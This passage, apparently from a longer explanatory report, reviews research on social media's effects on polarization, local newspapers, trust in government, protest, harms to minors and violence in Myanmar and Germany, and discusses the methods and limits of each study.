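| Newest posts first | Like-minded sources made up 48.1% of the Facebook feed instead of 53.7% | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | Like-minded sources made up 51.1% instead of 53.7% | No significant change |
| Fewer like-minded posts | About a third less from like-minded sources | No measurable change |
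| Leaving Facebook | No Facebook feed | 0.031 SD lower, not significant after correction |
| Leaving Instagram | No Instagram feed | 0.030 SD lower, not significant after correction |

The chronological feed was better than the ranked feed in some ways and worse in others, so there was no clear reason to expect that switching to it would calm people down. On Facebook, it cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a blog post by a former Facebook researcher, reports that people also saw more political content from like-minded sources in the chronological feed than in the ranked one.

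The cut applied to all posts from like-minded sources, including those unrelated to politics. Much of what replaced them came from neutral sources rather than the other side. Links to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook at the time, so even a large change to the feed may have had little effect on the political information people saw. Echo chambers were also less extreme than many people assumed, since only about a fifth of users got more than 75% of what they saw from like-minded sources.

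Leaving the platform altogether is a much bigger change. The Facebook estimate for affective polarization had a p-value of 0.049, but it was no longer statistically significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for testing many outcomes. Still, the separate Facebook and Instagram samples gave almost the same result. Averaging the two gives a reduction of about 0.03 SD, with a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.05. This average was calculated after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than a planned test, but it suggests that a small effect is more likely than none. American affective polarization has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so 0.03 SD equals about a year and a half of that growth.

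Opinions on issues did not change detectably, and the data rule out changes larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. The same is true of belief that the election was legitimate. People who left Facebook took part in politics less, by 0.167 SD, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Voter turnout hardly changed. Those who left knew less about recent news but may have been slightly better at spotting false stories, such as the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent.

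Leaving Facebook may also have lowered support for Donald Trump, by the equivalent of 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden. The result narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance that the team had set in advance. If the effect is real, it would matter in a close election, but it is not a measure of polarization.

Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), they suggested that the changes may not have lasted long enough, that the platforms had already existed for many years, or that people get information from many other sources.

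### The feed that changed during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the chronological-feed study, to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The study's first readers did not know about this problem. The ranked feed was the control condition, so the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with one that changed partway through.

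The original study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a different Facebook dataset and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views fell by about 24% after the election. So a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage may have been temporary. The comparison is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the dates don't match exactly.

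Accounts differ on who knew about the changes. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta says it was open about them.

The criticism is mainly about misinformation. It also matters for polarization if the emergency ranking made the feed calmer, because the study would then have compared the chronological feed with an unusually calm algorithmic one. Facebook had toned down its ranking even before the election. *What can we learn from the first studies*, by Iyer (a former Facebook employee, not the Iyer who wrote the primer), describes how the company stopped promoting political posts based on the comments and reshares they were likely to attract. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the 2020 studies, says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About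 Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that their findings apply only to the algorithms in use that autumn.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the deactivation experiments. They ended on 4 November, the day after the election, and the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began only on 3 November.

### Experiments that found effects

Researchers have since found ways to change feeds without a company's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X, formerly Twitter, as people opened the site. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four. Before the experiment changed people's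 feeds, about a tenth of the posts they saw counted as hostile.

Piccardi and colleagues showed 727 participants either an ordinary feed or one that pushed hostile posts far down, which cut exposure to them by 91%. They showed another 529 either an ordinary feed or one with extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each effect with about three years of the national trend.

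The findings are more credible because the two experiments moved people in opposite directions and most participants did not notice any change. But both estimates are only just statistically distinguishable from zero. The final survey came the day after the experiments ended, so the effect might have faded within weeks. The team also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

In a larger experiment on X with different results, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 SD. For example, they became more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable.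 Affective polarization did not change in either direction.

Switching the ranked feed off had no effect on political opinions either. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the switch. If so, experiments that remove an algorithm, including Meta's chronological-feed study, can miss the influence it has already had. The explanation is plausible, but the people who switched the algorithm on differed from those who switched it off. About three-quarters of participants started on the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen to avoid it.

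Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test so far, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They invited other researchers to propose better ranking systems, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. A browser extension then applied one of the five systems, or none, to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election.

Taken together, the five systems lowered affective polarization by 0.027 SD and narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees, as people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Two systems had significant effects individually. One promoted compassionate and thoughtful posts and demoted insults and outrage (0.042 SD), and the other added news from a politically balanced list of outlets (0.044 SD). The estimates for the other three also showed reductions, but they were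 not significant.

Stray and colleagues found no improvement in empathy for the other side, support for political violence, knowledge of the news or well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing every feed might have a larger effect. But only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

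Their result shows that a redesigned feed can make people a little less hostile, but that doesn't mean existing feeds made them hostile. Adding balanced news might help even people whose dislike of the other party came entirely from cable television.

### Why did the experiments disagree?

Experiments on social media and affective polarization have found similar effects despite their differing headlines. The results differ mainly in whether they reached statistical significance. Leaving Facebook or Instagram lowered affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations (SD), which the researchers reported as no significant effect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a reduction of 0.027 SD and reported it as a success. In an earlier experiment, Facebook users who subscribed to news outlets from the other political side also showed a reduction of about 0.03 SD.

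The three Meta feed experiments and the hostile-post experiment on X seem to have had different results, most likely because they changed different things. Meta's experiments changed the order of posts or who they came from, which affected exposure to hostile posts only indirectly, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly. Changing who posts come from also has inconsistent effects. Showing people more posts from the other side increased polarization in an experiment on Twitter but reduced it in one on Facebook.

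The platform probably matters too. About a third of what participants in the hostile-post experiment saw on X was political, far more than the share of political news on Facebook. However, the definitions differ, and the team had excluded people with little politics in their feeds. The companies also treated political content differently. By 2020, Facebook was reducing the reach of divisive political content, while Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm was promoting conservative posts in 2023.

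The timing and length of the experiments explain less. Some of the researchers suggested that attitudes are hard to shift during a heated presidential campaign, but the hostile-post experiment and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge both took place during one. The shortest experiment, at one week, had the clearest effect on how people felt about the other party.

### From 0.03 standard deviations to a national trend

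Small experimental effects could still add up to a large national one. Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, makes this case in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, a summary for the Integrity Institute, where he is a fellow. He notes that the three Meta feed experiments found effects of less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise in polarization of 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. But he describes the experiments as cutting one person's exposure to political content on Facebook by 15% for a month and a half, while their friends and family carried on as before. His rough guess is that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure.

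Multiplying 0.03 SD by 10 to 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or 27% to 55% of the 40-year rise. These are upper bounds, because 0.03 SD is the largest effect the experiments allow and the real effect could be zero. Cunningham also says the results are consistent with social media causing the entire rise. That would require a multiplier of about 37, so the claim is best read as a statement about how little the experiments can rule out.

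Social media arrived halfway through the 40-year rise in polarization, so the full rise is an odd benchmark for its effect. If polarization grew by 9.3 points per decade after 2000, it grew by about 15 points, or 0.56 SD, between Facebook's launch in 2004 and 2020. Cunningham's upper limits on social media's effect would account for between about half and all of that growth.

The deactivation results provide a partial check on the multiplier. If cutting political content on Facebook by 15% lowered polarization by 0.03 SD, and the effect were proportional, cutting all of it would lower polarization by 0.2 SD. Leaving Facebook for five weeks cut all of it, but lowered polarization by 0.031 SD. So either the 15% cut lowered polarization by much less than 0.03 SD, or larger cuts don't have proportionally larger effects. Going from 15% to 100% accounts for a factor of nearly 7 in Cunningham's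 multiplier, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 to 3 for everything else, such as longer exposure, other platforms and the influence of friends. Applying that remaining factor to the deactivation result gives 0.05 to 0.09 SD, or 4% to 9% of the 40-year rise. Nobody has measured the true factor for years of exposure, and it could be much larger than 3.

Cunningham doubts that social media account for most of the rise in polarization. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media appeared, and he says much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. A lot of partisan argument still spreads through cable television and talk radio. He also says that other countries have not seen a similar increase. This is his weakest reason, because polarization has risen in many of them since 2000.

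On this evidence, social media probably made American polarization somewhat worse without being its main cause. The biggest uncertainty is about spillovers of the kind Felton describes. If politicians and journalists became more combative because it won them attention online, people who quit Facebook were still exposed to angrier politics, so comparing them with people who stayed would miss this effect.

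## What happened to newspapers, governments and protest movements?

Trials that pay people to leave a platform can't detect changes in institutions, so researchers compare whole towns, regions or cities that gained a technology at different times.

### How classified ads paid for reporting

Before the web, an American who wanted to sell a car or rent out a flat usually paid the local newspaper to print a short classified ad. In 2000, US newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from selling papers, according to *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021). Classified ads brought in 40% of the advertising money, or about a third of the combined total.

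The ads paid for reporting that readers would probably not have funded. A reporter who covers the city council needs years to learn the subject and find sources, and costs the same no matter how few people read the articles. People who never buy the paper still benefit if its reporting keeps the council honest. Many papers could afford such reporters because they had little local competition for ads.

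Craigslist, a website where people can post most classified ads free, took away much of this income. It began in San Francisco in 1995, expanded to other areas in 2000, and reached 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. By 2010, US newspapers' advertising revenue had fallen to $26 billion.

### What changed where Craigslist arrived?

Djourelova and colleagues followed more than 1,500 daily newspapers from 1995 to 2010 and compared them before and after Craigslist opened in their county. Craigslist hurt newspapers' income without giving their readers another source of news. It reached large, well-connected places first, so the researchers adjusted for population and the number of internet providers. After that adjustment, the date of its arrival was unrelated to the local paper's circulation or staff numbers.

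They also compared newspapers that had a classified-ads manager in 2000 with those that did not. Newspapers with a manager printed about 35% more pages of classifieds than similar newspapers without one, so they had more to lose. If the internet in general had caused the cuts, both groups should have made them.

| Outcome | Extra change where papers relied on classifieds |
|---|---|
| Jobs at the paper | 14% fewer |
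| Editors for politics | 0.15 fewer per paper, from an average of 0.63 |
| Articles naming local candidates for Congress | About 30% fewer |
| Copies sold per person | 4% lower |
| Split-ticket voting | 13% lower |
| An ideologically extreme candidate in the general election for the House | 7 percentage points more likely |

Newspapers lost 6% of their jobs on average, but those without a classifieds manager had no detectable losses. The job figures come from industry yearbooks, which listed about 21 jobs per newspaper. These were mostly for managers and editors, so the figures probably miss many ordinary reporters.

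Papers made few cuts to sports or entertainment. Gregory Martin, one of the researchers, said that "the local politics desk was cut first" (quoted in Butts, 2025, *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*). The papers were still as long as before, so each remaining editor had more pages to fill.

Readership fell among the kinds of people who usually read general news, but not among those who usually read the classifieds. This suggests that readers left because the paper had got worse, not because they no longer needed its ads. Seamans and Zhu's earlier *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2013) found that papers reliant on classifieds also raised their subscription prices, which could have driven some readers away. Djourelova and colleagues found no such increase in their larger set of papers. They also found no sign that people replaced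 the lost news with television, radio, national papers or websites.

Split-ticket voting means choosing one party's candidate for president and another party's for Congress. The researchers measured it by the gap in each county between the Republican vote shares in the two races. The gap averaged 11 points, and it shrank by about 1.4 points where papers had relied on classifieds. Voters who know little about a local candidate may vote by party label.

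The evidence on voting is weaker than the evidence on newsrooms. The researchers called candidates extreme if their donors' politics placed them outside the middle half of House candidates in 2000. By this standard, about three-quarters of general elections already had an extreme candidate. The researchers also adjusted for many local characteristics, but papers with a classifieds manager tended to be larger, and politics in the places they served may still have changed for other reasons.

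Djourelova and colleagues published a revised version of their study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. According to Butts, it found that mentions of candidates for Congress fell by 12% on average. The 30% in the table comes from the earlier version and applies only to newspapers that relied on classifieds. Butts reports that coverage of national politicians also fell in the revised version. The earlier version had found no change for the president and party leaders, whom newspapers can cover with articles from news agencies.

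### How much local news is left?

Craigslist had no detectable effect on the number of newspapers in a county up to 2010. Papers shrank first, and many closed later, after Google and Facebook had taken much of the remaining advertising.

Nearly 3,500 American newspapers have closed since 2005, a decline of 39%, according to 2025 figures from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, reported in the Courier-Herald. Newspaper employment fell from 365,460 to 91,500 by 2024. Daily papers used to sell 50 to 60 million copies and now sell just over 15 million, according to Fortune (2025).

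Nearly three newspapers a week closed in 2026, up from more than two a week the year before, according to Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). The number of counties with no local news source rose by 26 to 238, the largest increase in at least five years. Twenty years ago there were about 150, according to a summary of Medill's 2025 report republished by Claremont McKenna College. Another 1,524 counties had only one source by 2025. Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) reports that local news websites are multiplying, but according to Fortune there are too few to replace what has been lost.

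Jianing Li and Michael Wagner, who also observed Meta's 2020 election studies, examined what people do when they lose a local paper. Issaquah Reporter's *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed* (2026) reports that these people also read less mainstream national news and turn to more partisan sources. Those who do are more likely to believe false claims made by their own party's leaders. The Craigslist study, by contrast, found no switch to other news, but its data end in 2010, when there was less partisan news online.

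The internet was very probably the main cause of the collapse of newspapers since 2005, though nobody has measured how many would have survived without it. It took the classifieds, much of the other advertising and many of the readers. A study of Norway by Bhuller and colleagues found that newspaper circulation fell a lot as broadband spread. The 2008 recession also reduced newspaper advertising, and Angelucci and colleagues, cited by Djourelova and colleagues, argue that commercial television had earlier hurt newspapers and reduced coverage of local politics.

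### Did mobile internet lower confidence in government?

3G was the first generation of mobile networks to make it practical to browse the web on a phone, and it gave many people outside rich countries their first internet connection. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2022) combined maps of 3G's spread with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. It compared changes in approval of the government between regions where 3G coverage grew faster and slower.

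On average, approval of governments fell as internet coverage grew. It fell only where governments did not censor the internet, and it fell further where they censored newspapers and television. We would expect this if people were learning things online, such as government scandals, that newspapers and television had not reported.

The drop in approval also seems to have been related to real corruption. In the few countries with the least corruption, people with 3G instead had a higher opinion of their governments. The Panama Papers, leaked in 2016, were documents about offshore companies, some of them linked to politicians. In regions with 3G, revelations like these made people see their government as more corrupt.

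Lower confidence can therefore be a benefit. Suppose a minister steals from the road budget, and 70% of people approve of the government because state television never mentions the theft. If approval drops to 60% once people can read about it, their view of the government is more accurate, and the next minister has more reason not to steal. In a survey that measures only confidence, this would look like damage to an institution.

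More worryingly, Guriev and colleagues found that as 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties, which campaign against the whole political establishment, gained them. Other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had learned only that the governing party was corrupt, any rival could have benefited. The scandals may have discredited all the established parties, or populists' messages may have spread better online, and the election results fit both explanations.

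Governments that censor the internet also tend to punish critics, so people there may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they disapprove. Some of the missing effect in those countries could be due to fear rather than ignorance.

The main result is also open to doubt, because phone companies build networks where they expect customers, so regions that gained 3G early may have been changing in other ways. Europe also had a financial crisis and a rise in immigration during these years, and both helped populists. Comparing regions removes the effects of national events only if those events affected all regions alike. Frequent lightning damages phone equipment and slows the spread of networks, so Guriev and colleagues used it to check the result, which held. Still, the study measures the effect of having the internet on a phone, not the effect of social media alone.

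### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

People who dislike a government often stay at home because one protester achieves little and risks arrest. Social media could change this by spreading damaging information about the government, which makes more people angry, or by helping people who are already angry to agree on a time and place and see that others are coming.

In December 2011, Russians in many cities protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, asked whether cities with more users of VK, Russia's most popular social network, had more protests. Simply comparing cities could mislead, because a city with many young, educated people might have both more VK users and more protesters.

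The researchers avoided this problem by using an accident of VK's history. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, just after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University, and first offered it to students there. Their friends and relatives at home then joined, so VK grew faster in cities that happened to have more students at the university when Durov was there. The researchers adjusted for the number of students each city had sent a few years earlier or later, since those numbers reflect the city's usual links with the university.

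In the results that the researchers now prefer, a city that sent 10% more students in Durov's years had about 1.4% more VK users in 2011 and was about 0.6 percentage points more likely to have a protest. Dividing 0.6 by 1.4 gives the estimate that 1% more VK users made a protest 0.43 points more likely, or 4.3 points for 10% more. The original paper estimated that 10% more VK users made a protest 4.6 points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19%. Only 13.4% of the 625 cities in the data had a protest, so this is a large effect.

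VK seems to have increased protests more by helping people organise than by turning them against the government. Support for pro-government parties and candidates was higher where VK had more users. The effect on protests was stronger in larger cities, where it is harder to organise by word of mouth. Among the larger cities, those where users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. Both networks carried news of the fraud, but people can't easily coordinate with friends who use a different one.

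The researchers found a serious problem in their own study. In a 2023 *Online Corrigendum*, they reported that 58 of the 625 cities had the wrong map coordinates, which affected the adjustments for each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, 10% more students in Durov's years predicted only 0.3% more VK users, which is indistinguishable from zero. Dividing 0.6 by 0.3 would mean that 10% more VK users made a protest about 20 points more likely, but the data were compatible with almost any answer, including no effect.

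Enikolopov and colleagues call this a technical problem. The two distances are almost identical for most Russian cities, with a correlation of 0.98, and the researchers argue that including both makes the estimate unreliable. When they used driving distances instead, the estimate returned to 4.3 points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 11.6. Using only one of the straight-line distances gave similar results.

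This explanation isn't fully convincing. When two adjustments are nearly identical, it is hard to separate their effects, but that shouldn't by itself weaken the estimate for something else. Yet the link between students and VK users shrank by almost four-fifths, while its margin of error stayed about the same as in the version with driving distances. That suggests geography explains some of the link. The instrument-based estimate is also about eight times the 0.5 points found by simply comparing cities with more and fewer VK users.

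Some of the evidence still holds after the correction. Cities that sent more students to Durov's university while he studied there were still more likely to protest in 2011, and the number of students they sent in earlier or later years had no clear effect. In the original paper, VK use in 2011 also did not predict protests from before VK existed. So VK probably helped to spread the protests, but the 4.3-point estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

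### Mobile phones and protest in Africa

In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012, when many people were getting their first mobile phone. They compared areas with and without a phone signal and, like Guriev and colleagues, used lightning to account for companies' choices about where to build phone masts.

Phones led to more protests during economic downturns, but made much less difference in better times. Having a phone signal made people's decision to protest depend more on the state of the economy, which Manacorda and Tesei attribute to better information, and more on whether their neighbours were protesting, which they attribute to better coordination.

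Journalists may hear about more protests in places with a phone signal, so some of the increase could come from more reporting rather than more protests. Manacorda and Tesei also used surveys that asked people whether they had protested, which makes this less likely to explain the whole result. The study is mostly about calls and text messages, so it supports the general idea that easier communication helps protesters, rather than anything specific to social media.

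### The same tools in the hands of the state

In slides for a 2019 talk, Guriev and colleagues contrasted optimists, who see the internet as a "liberation technology", with pessimists, who point to its use for propaganda and surveillance. The two views are compatible, because police can also read the public posts that protesters use to arrange where to meet. *Facebook Causes Protests* (2021), a study of many countries, makes this point.

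China shows how this can work without a complete ban on political talk. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu found in 2017 that Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, carried millions of posts about protests, and that these helped predict specific events. They also found that many posts accused officials of corruption, which can help a central government monitor local officials. Enikolopov and colleagues note that places with more Weibo users had more protests and strikes, though this is only a correlation.

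VK also came under pressure from the state. Durov left the company in 2014 and said the Russian security service had demanded data on people who used VK to organise protests in Ukraine.

Studies of protest count the protests that happened, so they can easily miss those that the police prevented by reading the plans. They also measure turnout more often than political change. Vladimir Putin won the presidential election three months after the Russian protests. If VK raised both protest turnout and support for the government, as the original study found, it could have either weakened or strengthened the government's hold on power overall.

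### Do the effects depend on the type of government?

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues systematically reviewed 496 articles on digital media and democracy. The studies linked digital media to more political participation and greater use of political information, often in autocracies and new democracies. They also linked it to lower trust, more populism and more polarization, especially in established democracies.

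A likely reason is that people start with different access to information and to each other. Where the state controls television and forbids meetings, a phone provides information and contacts that people could not get otherwise. In a country with a free press, people already have both, so the internet adds less, and it can hurt them by taking advertising from the newspapers that inform them.

The pattern is less simple than benefits for citizens of dictatorships and harms for democracies. Much of the evidence in the review is correlational, and researchers have studied some countries far more than others. Counting a fall in trust as harm assumes that the earlier trust was justified, which the 3G study gives reason to doubt. In autocracies, more participation benefits citizens only if the state doesn't use the same technology to punish them for it.

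### Which of these effects were large?

The effect on local newspapers was not moderate by two of the four meanings of "moderate" set out at the start. American newspapers' annual advertising revenue fell by $23 billion, or almost half, between 2000 and 2010. However, much of that money was saved by people who could now sell a car without paying for an ad, so the industry's loss overstates the loss to the country. Less reporting on local government also harms people who never bought a paper, and revenue figures don't include that harm.

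The internet probably accounts for most of the decline in newspaper jobs since 2005, but Craigslist alone accounts for much less. It cut jobs by 6% on average, compared with a fall of 75%, although the two figures count different jobs over different years.

The political effects are harder to classify. Mobile internet, economic crisis and immigration all helped populist parties in Europe, but the 3G study does not rank them. Even a small effect could matter in a close election or decide which parties can form a coalition. If the published estimate for VK is right, 10% more users would raise the chance of a protest by about a third, which is large compared with the effects of most other causes. But the data are also compatible with a rise of about an eighth, and with much less if the researchers' correction is wrong.

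None of these studies shows the internet bringing down an established democracy, but they were not designed to detect rare disasters such as ethnic violence or the collapse of a democracy.

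## Which rare but severe harms, and rare but large benefits, do averages miss?

Most of the studies described so far estimate an average, such as the change in mood among everyone who left Facebook. An average can be close to zero even if a few people suffered badly and others gained a great deal.

Suppose 1,000 teenagers join a social network and rate their lives from 0 to 10. Blackmailers target ten of them, whose ratings fall by 4 points. Twenty lonely teenagers make close friends, and their ratings rise by 2 points. The other 970 ratings stay the same. The losses and gains each total 40 points, so the average effect is zero.

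Even without the twenty who benefited, the average would fall by only 0.04 points, or 0.02 SD. To detect that reliably, a trial would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups, roughly four times as many in total as the 2020 Facebook experiment had. In an average, one person's gain also offsets another's loss, which few people would accept if the loss is a child's suicide. For outcomes like suicide, it makes more sense to count the events, although the counts have problems too.

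### Sexual approaches to minors

The best-known figure is that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous seven days. It comes from a survey that Instagram ran in the summer of 2021, which Bejar (2023) described to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*. Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and consulted for Instagram from 2019 to 2021.

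The first figure Bejar sent to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was much higher, at 24.4%. According to Bejar's notes to the *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023), this was mistakenly a share of the 13- to 15-year-olds who had reported at least one bad experience of any kind, rather than of everyone that age. In the survey slides from Instagram (2024), which became a court exhibit, 54.1% of the age group had reported one. Multiplying 24.4% by 54.1% gives 13.2%, which matches the corrected figure.

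The survey asked, "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" and let people say whether it had happened in the last seven days. It did not define "unwanted sexual advances", so a single crude comment and weeks of pressure from an adult would both count as a yes. Among users of all ages who reported an advance, 93.8% said it came from a stranger, and 68.6% said it happened in private messages. About a third of respondents did not finish the survey, and those who did may have had more or fewer bad experiences than those who did not.

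A weekly figure is also a poor guide to how many teenagers are affected over a year. The yearly share must be somewhere between 13%, if the same teenagers receive advances every week, and almost 100%, if a new random 13% receive them each week.

Haidt and Rausch apply the 13% to all 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who they estimate use social media. This gives about 5.1 million a week (they print 5.7 million), but the 13% comes from a worldwide survey of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 and may not hold for other ages and platforms. There are about 13 million Americans aged 13 to 15. Even if all of them used Instagram, 13% would be 1.7 million a week, which is a third of Haidt and Rausch's total but still a large number of children.

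Other surveys give different figures because they ask about different things:

- Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, found in 2025 that one in four minors aged 9 to 17 had had a sexual interaction online, including one in six of those aged 9 to 12. Some of these were consensual exchanges between teenagers.
- The Canadian Centre for Child Protection cites an estimate that nearly a third of Canadians aged 13 to 18 have experienced online sexual victimization.
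- TIME (2025) reported on a survey by three campaign groups in which nearly 60% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had come across unsafe content and unwanted messages in the previous six months. Of those who got unwanted messages, nearly 40% said the sender wanted to start a sexual or romantic relationship. Meta called the study biased.

The campaign groups' survey took place a year after Instagram added new protections for teenagers. It can't show whether those protections worked, because its questions and time period differ from those of the 2021 survey.

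### Bullying

In the 2021 survey, 14.4% of boys aged 13 to 15 and 8.6% of girls said someone had bullied them on Instagram in the past week. But 27.4% of girls said other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves, compared with 14.6% of boys.

Instagram counted insults, threats, exclusion, damage to someone's reputation and inappropriate contact as bullying. But when Bejar's team at Facebook studied posts that teenagers had reported, it found that about half of the posts that led to the most intense bad experiences looked harmless to an outsider. One 16-year-old, for example, had reported a post about getting contact lenses. The post may have been a private joke at someone's expense, or the teenager may have pressed the wrong button.

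### Sextortion, and what official reports count

Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images. The blackmailer often poses as a girl, persuades a boy to send a nude photo, and then threatens to send it to his family unless he pays. In 2022 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, was receiving about 10,000 user reports of sextortion a month, according to court documents that Haidt and Rausch quote. A Snap employee thought this was probably a small fraction of the cases.

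Haidt and Rausch suggest that the number of blackmail victims across all platforms could be well over a million a year. The estimate depends almost entirely on the share of victims who report the blackmail. Snapchat's 120,000 reports a year would mean 240,000 victims if half of them reported it, but 12 million if only 1% did. Bejar found that 1% of Instagram users who had a bad experience reported the content, and that Instagram took down 2% of what they reported. But nobody knows whether people report blackmail more often than other bad experiences, such as insults.

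Police figures are much lower because they include only cases that reach the police. In the US, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations received more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023. They identified at least 12,600 victims, mostly boys, and linked at least 20 suicides to the crime. Twenty deaths among some 43 million Americans aged 10 to 19 would not show up in any study of average well-being.

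Reports of child sexual abuse images rose from 10.2 million in 2017 to 29.3 million in 2021, according to ParentsTogether Action's *Afraid, Uncertain, and Overwhelmed* (2023), a campaign group's survey of parents. Companies may have searched harder, and one image can lead to thousands of reports as people share it, so these figures don't show that three times as many children were abused.

### Would these harms have happened anyway?

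After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* argues that direct harms such as sextortion avoid the usual dispute about correlation and causation, because millions of young people report them. This is right about individual cases, since a boy who is blackmailed on Snapchat knows where it happened. But to say how much social media increased bullying and abuse overall, we would also need to know how much would have happened offline without it.

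Most of the harm from sexual approaches by strangers would probably not have happened without the internet, since few adults could contact thousands of unknown children before it. Bullying is harder to judge, because some online bullying may have replaced bullying in person. In Instagram's survey, only 17% of female targets and 12% of male targets knew the bully offline. That suggests most of the bullying was new, though a classmate using an anonymous account would look like a stranger.

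Causal estimates are scarce. In the broadband study described earlier, Churchill and Johnson pointed to cyberbullying as one likely cause of suicidal behaviour among girls. Bhuller and colleagues, cited by Müller and Schwarz in the study below, linked online pornography to an increase in sex crime. Neither study estimates how many minors are harmed because of a particular platform.

### Facebook and the killings in Myanmar

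In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Soldiers killed thousands of people, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. For years, Facebook posts had described the Rohingya as vermin or invaders, and some of these posts came from accounts the army secretly ran.

Investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument" for spreading hate in Myanmar, where for most users Facebook was the internet. They called the company's response slow and ineffective. Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the investigation, went further and told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" there.

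The investigators did not estimate how many people would have survived without Facebook, but they called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence. The number would be very difficult to estimate because the army planned and carried out most of the killing, and it had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived. The finding is strong evidence that people used Facebook to encourage hatred before and during mass killing. It is much weaker evidence of how many deaths Facebook caused, though even a small share of them would be a catastrophe.

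### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Researchers can learn more when there are many separate attacks to compare. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) used records of 3,335 incidents against refugees in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017. About two-thirds involved damage to refugees' homes, 534 were assaults, and 225 were arson attacks.

Müller and Schwarz counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party, and estimated what share of people in each of 4,466 municipalities were active on the page. In weeks with many such posts, attacks on refugees increased most in places with many AfD Facebook users. The AfD's share of the vote did not explain this pattern.

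Between a week with few posts about refugees and a week with many, attacks increased more in cities with higher AfD Facebook use. For two cities one standard deviation apart in use, such as Bochum and Hannover, the difference between their increases was equal to 35% of the average attack rate. This is not the share of attacks that Facebook caused, which Müller and Schwarz do not estimate.

By itself, the pattern could mean that Facebook users were reacting to the same events as the attackers. To test this, Müller and Schwarz looked at outages. Facebook had major technical problems in about nine of the 111 weeks, and local faults cut off the internet in particular towns. During these outages, the link between posts and attacks disappeared. The outages had nothing to do with how people in a town felt about refugees, so this is fairly good evidence that Facebook helped to spread the violence.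 Müller and Schwarz say that the hatred itself had other sources.

Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, object that Facebook may have changed when attacks took place rather than how many there were. Someone who already meant to attack a refugee home might do it in a week with many angry posts, and an outage might only delay the attack.

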